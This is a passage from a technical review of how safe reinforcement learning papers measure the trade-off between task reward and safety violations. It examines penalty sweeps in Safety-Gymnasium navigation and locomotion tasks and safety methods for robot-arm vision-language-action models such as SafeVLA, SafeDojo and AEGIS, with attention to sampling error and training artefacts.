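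They also changed the number of hazards after training and had the policy set λ from either stored training data or the robot's current observations. In the layout with few hazards, using current observations instead of stored data raised reward from 24.2 to 25.8, which the paper presents as a 6% gain, but it also raised cost from 12.4 to 17.2. In the crowded layout, it lowered cost from 36.6 to 33.2 and reward from 13.4 to 11.1. In both layouts, the method with the higher reward also had the higher cost, so both results look like moves along a frontier.

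The finished curve does not show the violations that occur during this kind of training. Because λ is random throughout, the robot keeps running unsafe versions of its policy until training ends, which Lee and colleagues name as a limitation. Their method would do much worse on a plot of violations during training.

### Thresholds that change at run time

Adding a filter to a trained policy and varying its cost budget can also trace a curve. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the policy's network frozen and shifts its choices towards actions whose predicted future cost fits the remaining budget. Across the budgets tested, this method gave the highest return in four of five environments and stayed within the budget at most levels. It exceeded the budget mostly when the budget was near zero, where even a small cost is too much. The curve is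 therefore least reliable at its low-budget end, which is the part an engineer with strict requirements would use.

A variant applies the threshold to each action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the remaining budget and time to calculate how much cost the next action may incur. Recovery RL, which hands control to a backup policy when the estimated risk passes a threshold, can be adjusted similarly.

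Loosening a safety threshold can reduce task success as well as increase violations. SAVED simulates each candidate plan several times and discards it if the number of simulations that break a constraint exceeds a threshold. Thananjeyan and colleagues varied this threshold on a task where a point must travel around a large obstacle. Raising it led to many more collisions, and with no threshold at all, most attempts ended in collision or failure. A collision ends the episode and rules out success. Each threshold also applied during learning, so the runs differ in what the robot had learned as well as in the threshold.

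### Pooling many policies

Dong and colleagues tested whether a cost signal predicted from the written rule trains better policies than one from a hand-written program that checks for violations. They plotted 200 trained policies for each kind of signal and joined the undominated ones with a curve. The predicted costs produced the better curve.

This method needs no planned sweep and can use policies that already exist. But Dong and colleagues do not say how the 200 policies differ, which could be in algorithm, settings, random seed or stage of training. If most of the policies are in one region of the plot, the curve will be well supported there but will rest elsewhere on one or two policies that happened to score well.

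### Sampling error

Every point on a measured frontier comes from a limited number of test episodes. If a policy truly succeeds with probability p, its measured success rate over n independent episodes has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.5 and n = 200, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually fall within 7 points of the true one. The difference between two such policies has a standard error of 5 points. The slope of a frontier is calculated from these differences, and neighbouring policies often differ by only a few points. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point would take 5,000 episodes per policy.

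Violation rates near zero also need careful interpretation. A policy that violates a constraint in 1.5% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of completing 200 episodes without a violation. Similarly, SAVED's 20 successes in 20 knot-tying attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 85%.

Testing all policies from the same starting positions helps because a difficult layout then affects all of them. Fan and colleagues do this within each group of policies, running 200 episodes per policy in each of LIBERO's four suites. However, more test episodes don't account for differences between training runs. If the same training procedure produces a noticeably different policy each time, the only remedy is to repeat the training several times.

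### Picking the best of many runs

A frontier consists of the best measured results, some of which are lucky. If 200 policies all have a true success rate of 50% and the same true rate of safety violations, and each is tested on 200 episodes, the highest measured success rate will be around 60% on average. With only 10 policies, it would be around 55%. Unlucky results don't offset this, because those policies are dominated and drop off the curve.

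Dong and colleagues use 200 policies on each side of their comparison, so neither side has more chances to get a good result by luck. A noisier method would still gain more from the selection. In nine of the twelve comparisons they report (reward and violation rate for three algorithms on two tasks), results varied more between runs with the hand-written costs. If anything, selection should therefore have favored the hand-written costs, but the predicted costs still did better.

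One training run can score higher than another because it produced a better policy or because it was lucky in testing. A better policy belongs on the frontier, since an engineer can save it and use it, but someone who trains once should not expect to match it. Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to retrain a model called π0.5, whose safe-episode rate was 85.0% at the start. The best of three retrained versions reached 94.5%, a gain of 9.5 points. The average was 90.8%, a gain of 5.8 points, so the other two must have averaged about 89%. Testing the best version again on fresh episodes would show how much of its lead was luck.

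The problem is worst when each point is a single episode. Liu and colleagues define the frontier of a set of recordings as the highest return that any recorded episode achieved at or below a given cost. A robot with a poor policy can do well in an episode because it started in an easy position, and they warn about such "lucky" episodes. Their method filters out isolated points with unusually high return and low cost before training.

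### Caution and learning speed

A strong penalty can slow learning, so a sweep of penalties with a fixed training time partly measures how fast the agent learns. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw this slowdown in the model-free algorithms they compared with SAVED, which were penalized for each collision. On the task with the large obstacle, an agent with a high penalty learned to avoid the obstacle but took much longer to learn to reach the goal, while one with a low penalty took more risks and succeeded more often.

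In an invented example, a weak penalty gives 60% success and a strong one 20% after 1,000 iterations, and 65% and 60% after 10,000. The measured loss in success from the stronger penalty is 40 points at the first stage and 5 at the second. In the same study, the model-free algorithms showed a more extreme version of this effect on the navigation tasks. During the first 100 iterations they mostly kept to the constraints but never reached the goal. On a plot made at that stage they would look like very cautious policies, although they had learned almost nothing. By 10,000 iterations, their best runs reached the goal on all four tasks.

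## Steep and flat stretches in navigation and locomotion

Measuring slopes requires a curve with many points. The March 2026 version of the sweep by Spoor and colleagues includes eight such curves for wheeled and legged robots, all from Safety-Gymnasium.

### Eight tasks at 25 penalty weights

Four of the tasks use the Point robot, which can turn and move forwards or backwards. It drives in circles (PointCircle), visits goals (PointGoal), presses buttons (PointButton) or pushes a box (PointPush), and touching certain objects or entering certain areas counts as a safety violation. In the other four, a simulated body has to run forward as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit. The bodies are a one-legged Hopper, a two-legged Walker2d, a HalfCheetah with one front and one back leg, and a four-legged Ant.

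For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained ten policies with PPO at each of the 25 penalty weights, for 35 million time steps per policy. The lowest weight was about 0.1, and each weight after that was roughly 1.2 times the one before. Further runs at chosen budgets brought the total to 2,480 runs. A single curve took 250 runs at about 23 core-hours each, or close to 5,800 core-hours, which may be why so few other studies trace one.

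Each run's score is its average return and cost over the last 5% of training. The curves show the smoothed mean of the ten runs. PPO's actions are partly random during training, so the scored robot behaves slightly more randomly than the one an engineer would deploy.

### Steep, straight and bent curves

On PointCircle, return rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and is nearly flat after that. Cutting the cost from 150 to 50 therefore loses very little return, while cutting it from 20 to 5 loses a lot.

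A similar pattern appears in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024), which trained five constrained algorithms on PointCircle with a cost budget of 25. The four undominated results had returns of 27.1, 31.5, 32.7 and 32.8 at costs of 1.1, 6.2, 12.9 and 109, so the return gained per unit of added cost fell from 0.87 to 0.18 and then to less than 0.001. This is weak support because the points come from different algorithms and three of the four costs have standard deviations about as large as the costs themselves. With the Car robot on the same task, returns stayed between 13.1 and 14.0 while costs ranged from 24 to 152.

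Spoor and colleagues describe the PointButton curve as close to a straight line, so each extra unit of cost adds about the same return everywhere. The curve can't be perfectly straight, since they recommend budgets for future studies from steeper and flatter stretches of each curve, and they chose 50 and 150 for PointButton.

They also recommend budgets of 20 and 150 for PointCircle, 15 and 40 for PointGoal, 10 and 50 for PointPush, and 5 and 400 for the running tasks, with 200 as a third budget for the Hopper. A budget of 25 is common in this literature. Ma and colleagues use it on all their Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses it on two goal tasks. Its position on the curve varies widely by task. It lies just past the steep stretch on PointCircle, inside a steep stretch on PointButton, and near the strict end for the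 running robots, whose costs go into the hundreds.

The curve's shape also depends on the training algorithm. In preliminary runs on PointCircle, Spoor and colleagues got a differently shaped curve with an algorithm called SAC.

### The Hopper's second steep stretch

The Hopper curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again. An ideal curve never gets steeper after it flattens, so the second steep stretch must come from how the policies were trained, selected or averaged.

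The flat middle stretch is probably real, at least for policies that PPO finds. Runs with adaptive multipliers returned 1,683 at a cost of 25, 1,713 at a cost of 347, and 1,683 at a cost of 358. The evidence for the upturn is weaker. Runs with a fixed penalty weight returned 1,980 at a cost of 429, but the standard deviations are 623 for return and 199 for cost. The average return is only 270 to 300 above the middle stretch, and its standard error is about 200 if the standard deviation measures the scatter between the ten runs.

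A few unusual runs could produce such a rise. If eight of ten runs returned 1,700 and two returned 3,100, the average would be 1,980 and the standard deviation about 560, close to what Spoor and colleagues measured. Most runs would then have got stuck in a local optimum with a slow gait, while two would have found a fast gait. Smoothing would turn the rise into a gentle slope.

It is also unclear how much of this stretch the sweep covered. The penalty weight listed for the point at 429 is 0.07, which is below the lowest weight in the sweep. It may be a misprint for 0.7, since the other three running tasks have weights between 0.53 and 0.79 at the same budget. If 0.07 is correct, the sweep barely reached the costs where the curve turns up.

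If the upturn is real, an engineer could alternate between the policy at cost 25 and the one at cost 429 to get an average return of about 1,920 at an average cost of 350. That return is over 200 higher than the policies trained near that cost achieved. The middle of the measured curve would then lie below what the robot can do, like policy B in the example with three policies.

The Hopper's physics is one possible reason for a sag. Each time step above the speed limit counts as one violation, however large the excess, so a robot that is going to break the limit should run as fast as possible. But it needs time to speed up and slow down, so short bursts may add little reward. Policies that sprint for most of an episode or not at all would then do well, while those in between would do badly. Checking this would require the Hopper's speed within single episodes, which the published averages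 don't show.

### Are speed limits more restrictive?

Spoor and colleagues find that the curves for the running tasks are generally steeper than those for navigation. They attribute the difference to the scale of return and cost, but also conclude that the running tasks have the more restrictive constraint. If scale explains the difference, that conclusion doesn't follow. Dividing all of Walker2d's rewards by 1,000 would make its curve look almost flat without changing the robot's behavior.

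Their results with fixed penalty weights make a better comparison possible. For each task they picked the two weights at which the smoothed curve crossed two chosen budgets, and trained at those weights. On PointGoal, with budgets of 10 and 25, the return went from 5.80 at a cost of 8.49 to 23.80 at a cost of 25.48. That is 1.06 per unit of cost. The running tasks had budgets of 25 and 400:

| Task | Return, tight budget | Cost | Return, loose budget | Cost | Extra return per unit of cost |
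|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,292 ± 604 | 6.31 ± 6.25 | 1,980 ± 623 | 429 ± 199 | 1.6 |
| Walker2d | 2,669 ± 61 | 2.96 ± 3.82 | 4,334 ± 1,189 | 410 ± 319 | 4.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,862 ± 67 | 4.82 ± 2.95 | 4,089 ± 1,972 | 284 ± 428 | 4.4 |
| Ant | −2,602 ± 6,697 | 0.52 ± 0.95 | 4,023 ± 982 | 506 ± 296 | 13.1 |

In raw units, Walker2d's curve is about four times as steep as PointGoal's, but in proportional terms PointGoal's is steeper. Moving from the looser setting to the stricter one on PointGoal cuts the cost by two thirds and the return by 76%. On Walker2d, the same move cuts the cost by 99% and the return by 38%.

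Economists summarise such comparisons with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity per one per cent change in another. Between two operating points with returns R₁ and R₂ and costs C₁ and C₂, the average elasticity is

ε = ln(R₂/R₁) / ln(C₂/C₁).

The measure is about 1.3 for PointGoal, 0.10 for Walker2d and Hopper, and 0.09 for HalfCheetah, and it doesn't depend on the units of return or cost. By this measure, the hazards are far more restrictive than the speed limit over the ranges tested.

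Those ranges are very different, though, and a ratio is unreliable when one of the costs is close to zero. Neither problem restores the original ranking. If Walker2d's low cost were 6 instead of 3, its elasticity would only rise to 0.11. An adaptive multiplier also gave Walker2d a return of 3,128 ± 77 at a cost of 22.6 ± 5.6. At the strict end, between costs of 3 and 23, the elasticity is 0.08, still far below PointGoal's.

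Return also has no natural zero, so percentage changes in it can mislead. Simulated walking tasks often add a fixed bonus for every time step in which the robot stays upright, which makes any loss look small in percentage terms. Even if 1,000 of Walker2d's return at both settings came from such a bonus, the rest would only double for the 139-fold increase in cost.

Raw slopes are still useful within a single task. In Walker2d, return rises by about 23 units per unit of cost between costs of 3 and 23, but by only about 3 per unit between 23 and 410. The curve is steepest where the budget is strictest, as in PointCircle. Return rises by 459 over the first stretch, which is large compared with the scatter at its two ends.

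The Ant's slope of 13.1 is misleading because training failed at the tight setting, where the average return was −2,602. Adaptive multipliers with the same budget of 25 got returns of 3,387 and 3,332 at costs of 28 and 19. Using the first of these results as the lower point reduces the slope to 1.3.

### Getting rid of the last violations

None of these curves reaches zero cost. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tried to reach it in *AutoCost* with Safety Gym's Point robot, which drives to goals among hazards. They used PPO with an adaptive multiplier and CPO (constrained policy optimization), which takes small training steps and checks each against an estimate of the resulting cost. The average cost settled at 0.5 when the budget was 0.5, but neither algorithm reached zero when the budget was zero.

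They then tried negative budgets, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations at a budget of −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but its return dropped a lot because CPO ignores the reward and works only on reducing cost when it can never meet the budget. The other algorithm behaved much as it had with a budget of zero, probably because its update rule already raises the multiplier after any violation at that budget and never lowers it. A negative budget only makes the multiplier climb faster.

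Another way to be stricter is to penalize the robot for coming near a hazard as well as for entering it. He and colleagues tested a range of widths for this safety margin. The margin they label "3x" eliminated violations with both algorithms, but its return was lower than that of the best alternative they found.

That alternative came from an automated search that tested 50 candidate cost functions per round, each a neural network with 41 parameters that takes the robot's obstacle sensor readings as input. The search kept the best tenth and altered them at random to make the next 50. Once enough candidates had eliminated violations, it kept those with the highest return. The winning function also penalizes the robot for being close to a hazard. Like the 3x margin, it resulted in no violations, but its return was much higher.

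The steepness at the strict end therefore depends partly on how the engineer makes the robot careful. A wide margin around every hazard probably closes gaps that the robot could drive through safely. The search had an advantage in this comparison because it chose by return among hundreds of candidates, while the margins came in only a few sizes. But the function it chose also eliminated violations on tasks and with a robot it had not been selected for, so luck can't be the whole explanation.

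Some loss of return remained even so. Both algorithms earned less with the new cost function than without it.

### Legged robots and real hardware

A four-legged robot usually has to satisfy several constraints at once. Ma and colleagues trained a Go1, a small quadruped, to follow speed commands under eight constraints, each with a budget of 2. Only three were closely related to the reward: those on abrupt changes in the motor commands, rolling and pitching of the body, and vertical bouncing.

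Ma and colleagues did not repeat the training at other budgets, but in one comparison they trained an existing constrained algorithm with loose budgets that they gradually tightened to 2. Its reward was high in the early and middle parts of training and fell as the budgets shrank, ending at 0.86 ± 0.03 on a normalised scale. Their own method, which alternates between raising reward within the current budget and cutting cost without losing the reward, ended at 0.93 ± 0.02 under the same final budgets. So at least part of the existing algorithm's drop came from how it was trained rather than from the tighter budgets, and a slope measured along its run would have been too steep. The highest of the three costs for any method's final policy was 1.69, below the budget of 2, so the results give little evidence about the effect of a budget of 3.

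*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) takes a similar approach to constrained walking, but automatically reduces the weight on the task reward, relative to the penalties, as the robot nears a limit. A 60-kg quadruped kept violations near zero through several learning trials, and a physical quadruped learned to walk in under an hour without falling. Legged robots can evidently learn at the strict end of the curve, but it is unknown how much faster or better these robots would have walked with a looser limit.

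*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) tested a real wheeled robot at several levels of caution. The robot's policy was trained in simulation and takes the level of caution as an input. One way to set that level is to judge an action by the average of its worst outcomes, for example the worst quarter (cautious) or the worst three quarters (bolder). The robot drove a 53.7-metre office course once in each direction at every setting.

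Over two drives per setting, the method took 221 seconds in total at both the cautious and the bolder setting, with no collisions at the first and one at the second. With a second measure of risk, the cautious setting took 226 seconds without a collision and the bolder one took 214 seconds with one. These results suggest a very flat trade-off, in which avoiding a collision adds at most 12 seconds, but two drives per setting are too few to establish this. A separate baseline had no collisions at any of its four settings, but took 269 seconds at the most cautious, compared with 213 to 218 at the others. Two drives therefore showed no safety benefit from the baseline's extra caution on this course.

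Some sweeps vary a "budget" that has little to do with the trade-off curve. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) trains navigation policies with collision budgets of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 50, but these set how many collisions the robot may have in training before its surroundings reset, not what the finished policy may do. The main benefit over resetting at the first collision was faster early learning.

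### What makes a stretch steep

On a running task, each time step above the speed limit counts as one violation, so the slope is roughly the extra reward the robot can earn in one time step by speeding. For Walker2d, that averages about 4. A lower speed limit would presumably steepen the curve, because it would widen the gap between the limit and the robot's top speed. Spoor and colleagues kept the limits fixed, so their sweep doesn't test this.

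On goal tasks, the trade-off probably arises because hazards lie on the shortest route, and detours around them leave time for fewer goals. In He and colleagues' description, each goal earns a reward of 1 on top of the reward for getting closer. If Spoor and colleagues' task uses the same reward, PointGoal's slope of 1.06 means that an extra time step inside a hazard zone gains the robot at most about one more goal, and less if the goals are far apart.

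Lee and colleagues came closest to testing this idea when they changed the number of hazards after training. The slope between their two results is about 0.33 in the layout with few hazards and 0.68 in the crowded layout. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is at most weak evidence because each layout has only two points and the points come from different sources of data.

The flat stretches may arise partly because collisions cluster. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in danger again soon afterwards, so a few episodes build up very high safety costs. A slightly more careful policy that avoids the first collision would also avoid the later ones. A small detour would therefore greatly reduce the total cost, making the curve flat at the risky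 end.

There is better evidence for a non-physical cause, which is that training fails under strict constraints. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a speed limit to the goal task, so the robot had to drive slowly as well as avoid hazards. They report cost as a share of the budget, for whichever constraint is closest to its limit or furthest over it. With standard training, which added up the penalties, the Point robot had a return of 1.5 ± 1.2 and a cost of 1.03 times the budget. This result might suggest that the two constraints together make the task nearly impossible.

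Yao and colleagues then changed only how training combines the constraints. Speeding and hitting things tend to go together, so adding both penalties pushes the policy twice in the same direction and makes it too cautious. Their method leaves out constraints whose effect on the policy nearly duplicates or opposes that of another, and applies one of the rest at random in each update. Under the same rules, the return rose to 16.7 ± 2.1, with safety cost at 0.84 times the budget. The Car robot's return rose from 0.2 to 30.6, while its safety cost stayed almost the same, slightly over budget in both cases. The original training method had therefore caused nearly all of the loss in return that seemed to come from the speed limit.

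They also added a minimum speed, which conflicts with the other rules. With their method, the Point robot still achieved a return of 18.1, but the Car's return fell to 2.2 ± 5.2. Perhaps a car can't steer between hazards within such a narrow range of speeds, or perhaps training got stuck again. A car policy with a good return inside all three budgets would show that the task is possible, but none of the methods they compared produced one.

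Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, suggest two ways in which training with an adaptive multiplier can go wrong near the limit. The policy can swing back over budget as the multiplier falls, and the network that predicts future reward may predict poorly inside the safe region because it has learned mostly from behaviour outside it or at its edge. Both problems would lower return most at budgets the policy struggles to meet, making the curve look steeper there than it is. To address them, they pull the policy towards a nearby action with a lower predicted cost whenever it appears to be over budget. They report far fewer violations, with returns about as good or better.

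## Manipulation and language-driven policies

Spoor and colleagues trained 250 small policies for each curve. Doing the same with a vision-language-action model would be very expensive. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for teaching such a model to avoid obstacles, uses 32 data-centre GPUs for one stage of training and trains a separate policy for each task. Studies of robot arms therefore tend to test only a few levels of caution, and their results rarely trace a curve.

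### Lifting a block without toppling the others

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) ran an early sweep with much smaller policies in *Recovery RL*. They trained a simulated gripper to lift a red block out of a group without toppling any block. An episode ends when the gripper lifts the block or when any block tilts by 15 degrees or more.

The method comes from the same group as SAVED and uses two policies. The task policy learns only to complete the task, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce danger. At every time step another network, the safety critic, estimates how likely the task policy's next action is to lead to a violation. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from 20,000 recorded time steps, 363 of which contain a violation, so the robot doesn't have to discover by itself every way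 of toppling a block.

Thananjeyan and colleagues trained Recovery RL at several thresholds. They also varied the penalty weight in three rival methods, one that keeps the weight fixed and two that adapt it from a chosen starting value. For each setting, they counted successes and violations throughout training and averaged the counts over 10 runs. They reported in 2020 that the rivals were fairly sensitive to the penalty weight, while Recovery RL kept violations relatively low and task performance steady over a range of thresholds.

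Results that barely change with the threshold make it easier for an engineer to choose one, but they cluster too tightly to show the slope of a trade-off curve. The critic's discounting of future violations may partly explain the clustering. The discount factor for this task was 0.85 per time step, so a violation that is certain to happen in six steps counts as 0.38, and one that is certain to happen in eight counts as 0.27. Lowering the threshold from the chosen value of 0.35 to 0.25 would therefore activate the recovery policy eight steps before a certain violation instead of six. The two extra steps might not help much, since about 98% of the violations on this task happened when the recovery policy was already in control.

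The counts also limit the shape the points can form. Each episode ends in at most one success or one violation, so in a run of 1,000 episodes a robot with 600 violations can't have more than 400 successes. Successes therefore have to decrease at the risky end of the plot, however good the policies are. The counts also include early training, so a method that learns faster can do better on both axes without being more cautious.

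Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximise the ratio (successes + 1) / (violations + 1). In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next-best method. But this ratio favours caution. A hypothetical run with 300 successes and 9 violations scores about 30, while one with 800 successes and 40 violations scores about 20, although many people would accept 31 more toppled blocks for 500 more successful lifts. The researchers may therefore have chosen settings from the cautious ends of the rival methods' trade-off curves.

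The threshold seems easier to set than a penalty weight. Across the six simulated tasks, the best fixed penalty ranged from 20 to 3,000, while the best threshold stayed between 0.05 and 0.35. A threshold is a discounted probability, so it has the same scale on every task, unlike a penalty weight.

### A household robot with a safety budget

Later work applied budgets to vision-language-action models. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned SPOC, a model trained by imitating simulated demonstrations, using reinforcement learning with an adaptive multiplier. The study set the budget at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, an earlier fine-tuning method that optimizes only task success. It also tested a version of FLaRe that subtracts safety costs from the reward. The table gives the success rate and average cost per episode for three kinds of task in Safety-CHORES.

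| Method | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and fetch an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, before fine-tuning | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

SafeVLA has higher success and lower cost than every other method in the comparison on all three tasks, so each task has only one undominated point and there is no trade-off slope to measure. Taken alone, the two FLaRe results for finding objects would suggest that safety reduces success, because the penalty lowered success by 7 percentage points and cost by 7.6 units, but neither version is on the frontier.

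Zhang and colleagues summarise SafeVLA's gain over FLaRe as an 83.58% lower cost and a 3.85% higher success rate. The cost figure matches the costs summed over the three tasks, so it mostly reflects fetching, where FLaRe's cost was highest. The success figure is a relative gain, equal to about three percentage points. This gain may be due to chance, but the reduction in cost is much too large to explain that way. The paper's correlations between cost and success, together with their p-values, imply about 190 test episodes per method. If the success rates come from similar numbers of episodes, SafeVLA's 4-point lead at finding objects has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

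The researchers also tested budgets of 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's cost on the object-finding task, or about 1.2, 2.3 and 5.8 units per episode. Stricter budgets led to lower achieved costs, and the strictest might have slightly reduced success. These results fit a curve that is steep only at very low cost, but three settings are too few to locate the bend, and a slight loss of success is hard to tell from sampling error.

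In another sweep, Zhang and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with several fixed penalty weights. The multiplier achieved a higher success rate than any fixed weight that met the same cost limit. In theory the two approaches reach the same frontier, so the difference must come from training or the choice of weights. A fixed penalty applies at full strength from the first update, when the robot still has a lot to learn, while a multiplier can grow gradually. The spacing of the weights could also matter. If the limit is 2.3 and two neighbouring weights give costs of 1 and 3, only the first meets the limit, and its cost is less than half of what is allowed. A policy trained with the multiplier that ends at a cost of 2 would then have a higher success rate than the first, even if all three policies were on the same curve.

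The training scenes also had a large effect. When finding objects, a robot trained in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards had a safety cost of 5.0 instead of 1.9 and a success rate of 64.5% instead of 86.5%. A newer method, *ShieldVLA*, reports 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher, averaged over five benchmarks.

### A filter that helped one model and hindered another

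AEGIS, the filter that Hu and colleagues built, starts with a vision-language model that looks at the scene and the instruction and names the object most likely to be in the way. Other software locates this object with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and a second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. If h is the distance between the two, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −10h,

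which means that the gripper may approach more slowly the closer it gets. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the model wanted.

The number 10 sets how cautious the filter is. In the researchers' model of the arm, a command of 1 moves the gripper at 0.2 metres per second. A gripper heading straight for an obstacle at that speed has to start slowing down 2 cm away. With a value of 2 instead of 10, it would have to start 10 cm away. Varying this number would trace a trade-off curve, but Hu and colleagues kept it at 10 and compared results with and without the filter.

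On SafeLIBERO, the base model π0.5 avoided collisions in only 17.1% of episodes, and the filter raised this to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success fell only on the long tasks, which require placing two objects in turn. It dropped from 54.3% to 46.3% on these tasks, while the share of collision-free episodes rose from 16.5% to 59.8%. With 400 episodes for each result, a drop of this size is probably real. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the model may then fail to return to the task.

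Better planning may reduce this loss. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English et al., 2026) reports 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success on SafeLIBERO. Its gains over methods that correct one step at a time were largest on long tasks, where small departures from familiar positions build up.

AEGIS had the opposite effect on success when *SafeDojo* added it to a different model, OpenVLA-OFT. In scenes with obstacles close to the target, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 36% to 18.5%, but task success fell from 52.1% to 32.4%. This is a steep trade-off, since success fell by more than one percentage point for each point of reduction in collisions.

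The difference may come from how often the models collided without the filter. π0.5 hit something in 83% of episodes, so the filter could rescue many attempts that collisions would have spoiled. The SafeDojo team had already fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on collision-free demonstrations, which left fewer collisions to prevent, while the filter could still push the arm into unfamiliar positions. The filter may also have worked less well in their setup, since it depends on accurate camera calibration. It also seems to have had less time on long tasks. Its failed episodes ended at 500 steps, while SafeVLA's episodes on one of these tasks averaged 584. But success also fell on the shorter tasks, so the time limit can't be the whole explanation.

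### Seven methods on the same obstacles

SafeDojo avoids dangerous practice by training a robot arm inside a video model, which predicts the camera image after each action. One network uses the predicted frames to determine whether the task has succeeded. Another estimates the probability that the arm will touch an obstacle at each of the next eight time steps. Each imagined episode's risk score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Training uses an adaptive multiplier to try to keep this score within a limit of 0.2.

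*SafeDojo* compares its method with six alternatives that started from the same fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT. WMPO and WoVR also train in video models but have no safety constraint. The results below are averages over sixteen tasks with obstacles near the target. The collision rates and the last column are calculated from the published results.

| Method | Task success | Episodes with a collision | Safe success | Share of successes that were safe |
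|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1% | 36.1% | 39.0% | 75% |
| AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 18.5% | 28.5% | 88% |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1% | 38.6% | 39.9% | 74% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 28.8% | 45.0% | 83% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 35.6% | 44.9% | 74% |
| WoVR | 50.6% | 40.5% | 37.6% | 74% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 27.3% | 53.3% | 83% |

Only SafeDojo and AEGIS are undominated on task success and collisions, and AEGIS is dominated too if the engineer accepts mixing policies across episodes. Running SafeDojo in 68% of episodes and leaving the arm switched off in the rest would match AEGIS's collision rate of 18.5%, with a success rate of about 44% compared with 32% for AEGIS.

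SafeDojo's safe success rate is 8 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's, but the same share of each method's successes was safe, so the gain comes mainly from completing more tasks. Specialised training may have contributed, since SafeDojo and WMPO, the two methods with the highest task success, each trained a separate policy for every task, while WoVR trained one for each group of four tasks.

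SafeDojo's lead disappears when the obstacles are farther from the target and in the arm's path, an arrangement none of the methods had trained on. SafeDojo succeeded in 57.0% of these episodes and collided in 26.3%, compared with 56.5% and 24.1% for SafeVLA. AEGIS succeeded in 33.1% and collided in 11.5%. AEGIS stays on the trade-off frontier even if methods can be mixed, because running SafeVLA only often enough to match AEGIS's collision rate would give about 27% success.

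On real Franka arms, a common type of laboratory robot, the ranking depended much more on whether collisions counted. WoVR completed the task in 66% of all attempts but did so safely in only 22%. SafeVLA completed 40%, with 36% completed safely, and SafeDojo completed 76%, with 70% completed safely. Each method had 50 attempts over five tasks, so SafeDojo's lead over WoVR in task success could be chance, but its lead in safe success is far too large to be chance.

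### Four starting weights on one task

*SafeDojo* also varied the adaptive multiplier's starting value. The task was to pick up a bowl from between two other dishes and put it on a plate, with an obstacle near the bowl. The table assumes 50 test episodes per setting because SafeLIBERO has 50 episodes per scenario and nearly all the published percentages are consistent with that number. The result for a starting value of 0.3 comes from a separate comparison on the same task.

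| Starting weight | Successes | Safe successes | Share of successes that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 (46%) | 19 (38%) | 83% |
| 0.2 | 37 (74%) | 29 (58%) | 78% |
| 0.3 | 30 (60%) | 24 (48%) | 80% |
| 0.6 | 18 (36%) | 13 (26%) | 72% |

As the weight increased, success rose and then fell, while the share of successes that were safe hardly changed. If 79% of successes had been safe at every setting, there would have been about 5, 8, 6 and 4 unsafe successes, and the actual numbers were 4, 8, 6 and 5. If the weight controlled caution in the usual way, raising it would have made successes safer and probably less frequent. The sweep seems to have changed how well the arm did the task much more than how carefully it did it.

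Most of the differences in task success are too large to be sampling error. The gap between 0.2 and 0.6 is 38 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, and the gap between 0.2 and 0.1 is 28 points, with a similar error. The 14-point gap between 0.2 and 0.3 could easily be chance.

However, the safe share does not measure safety in failed attempts. At 0.6 the arm failed in 32 episodes. It might have hit the obstacle in most of them, or it might have hovered at a safe distance until time ran out, in which case the higher weight would have made it more cautious. The collision rate over all episodes would show which happened, but it is available only for the 0.2 setting, where it was 28%.

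The starting weight is also an unusual setting to sweep, because training changes it. Each update changes the weight by 0.05 times the average predicted cost minus the budget of 0.2. At the policy the team selected, the predicted cost was about 0.10, so the weight would fall by 0.005 per update. A starting weight of 0.1 would then reach zero after 20 updates, 0.2 after 40 and 0.6 after 120. Training lasted between 20 and 100 updates, so the sweep may have changed how long the penalty lasted as well as how strong it was. Predicted costs were probably higher early in training, which would have slowed the fall or reversed it for a time.

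SafeDojo rescales reward and cost to the same spread within each group of 16 imagined episodes before combining the two, so its cost weight isn't the slope of the trade-off curve. A weight of 0.2 doesn't mean that one unit of cost offsets 0.2 units of reward.

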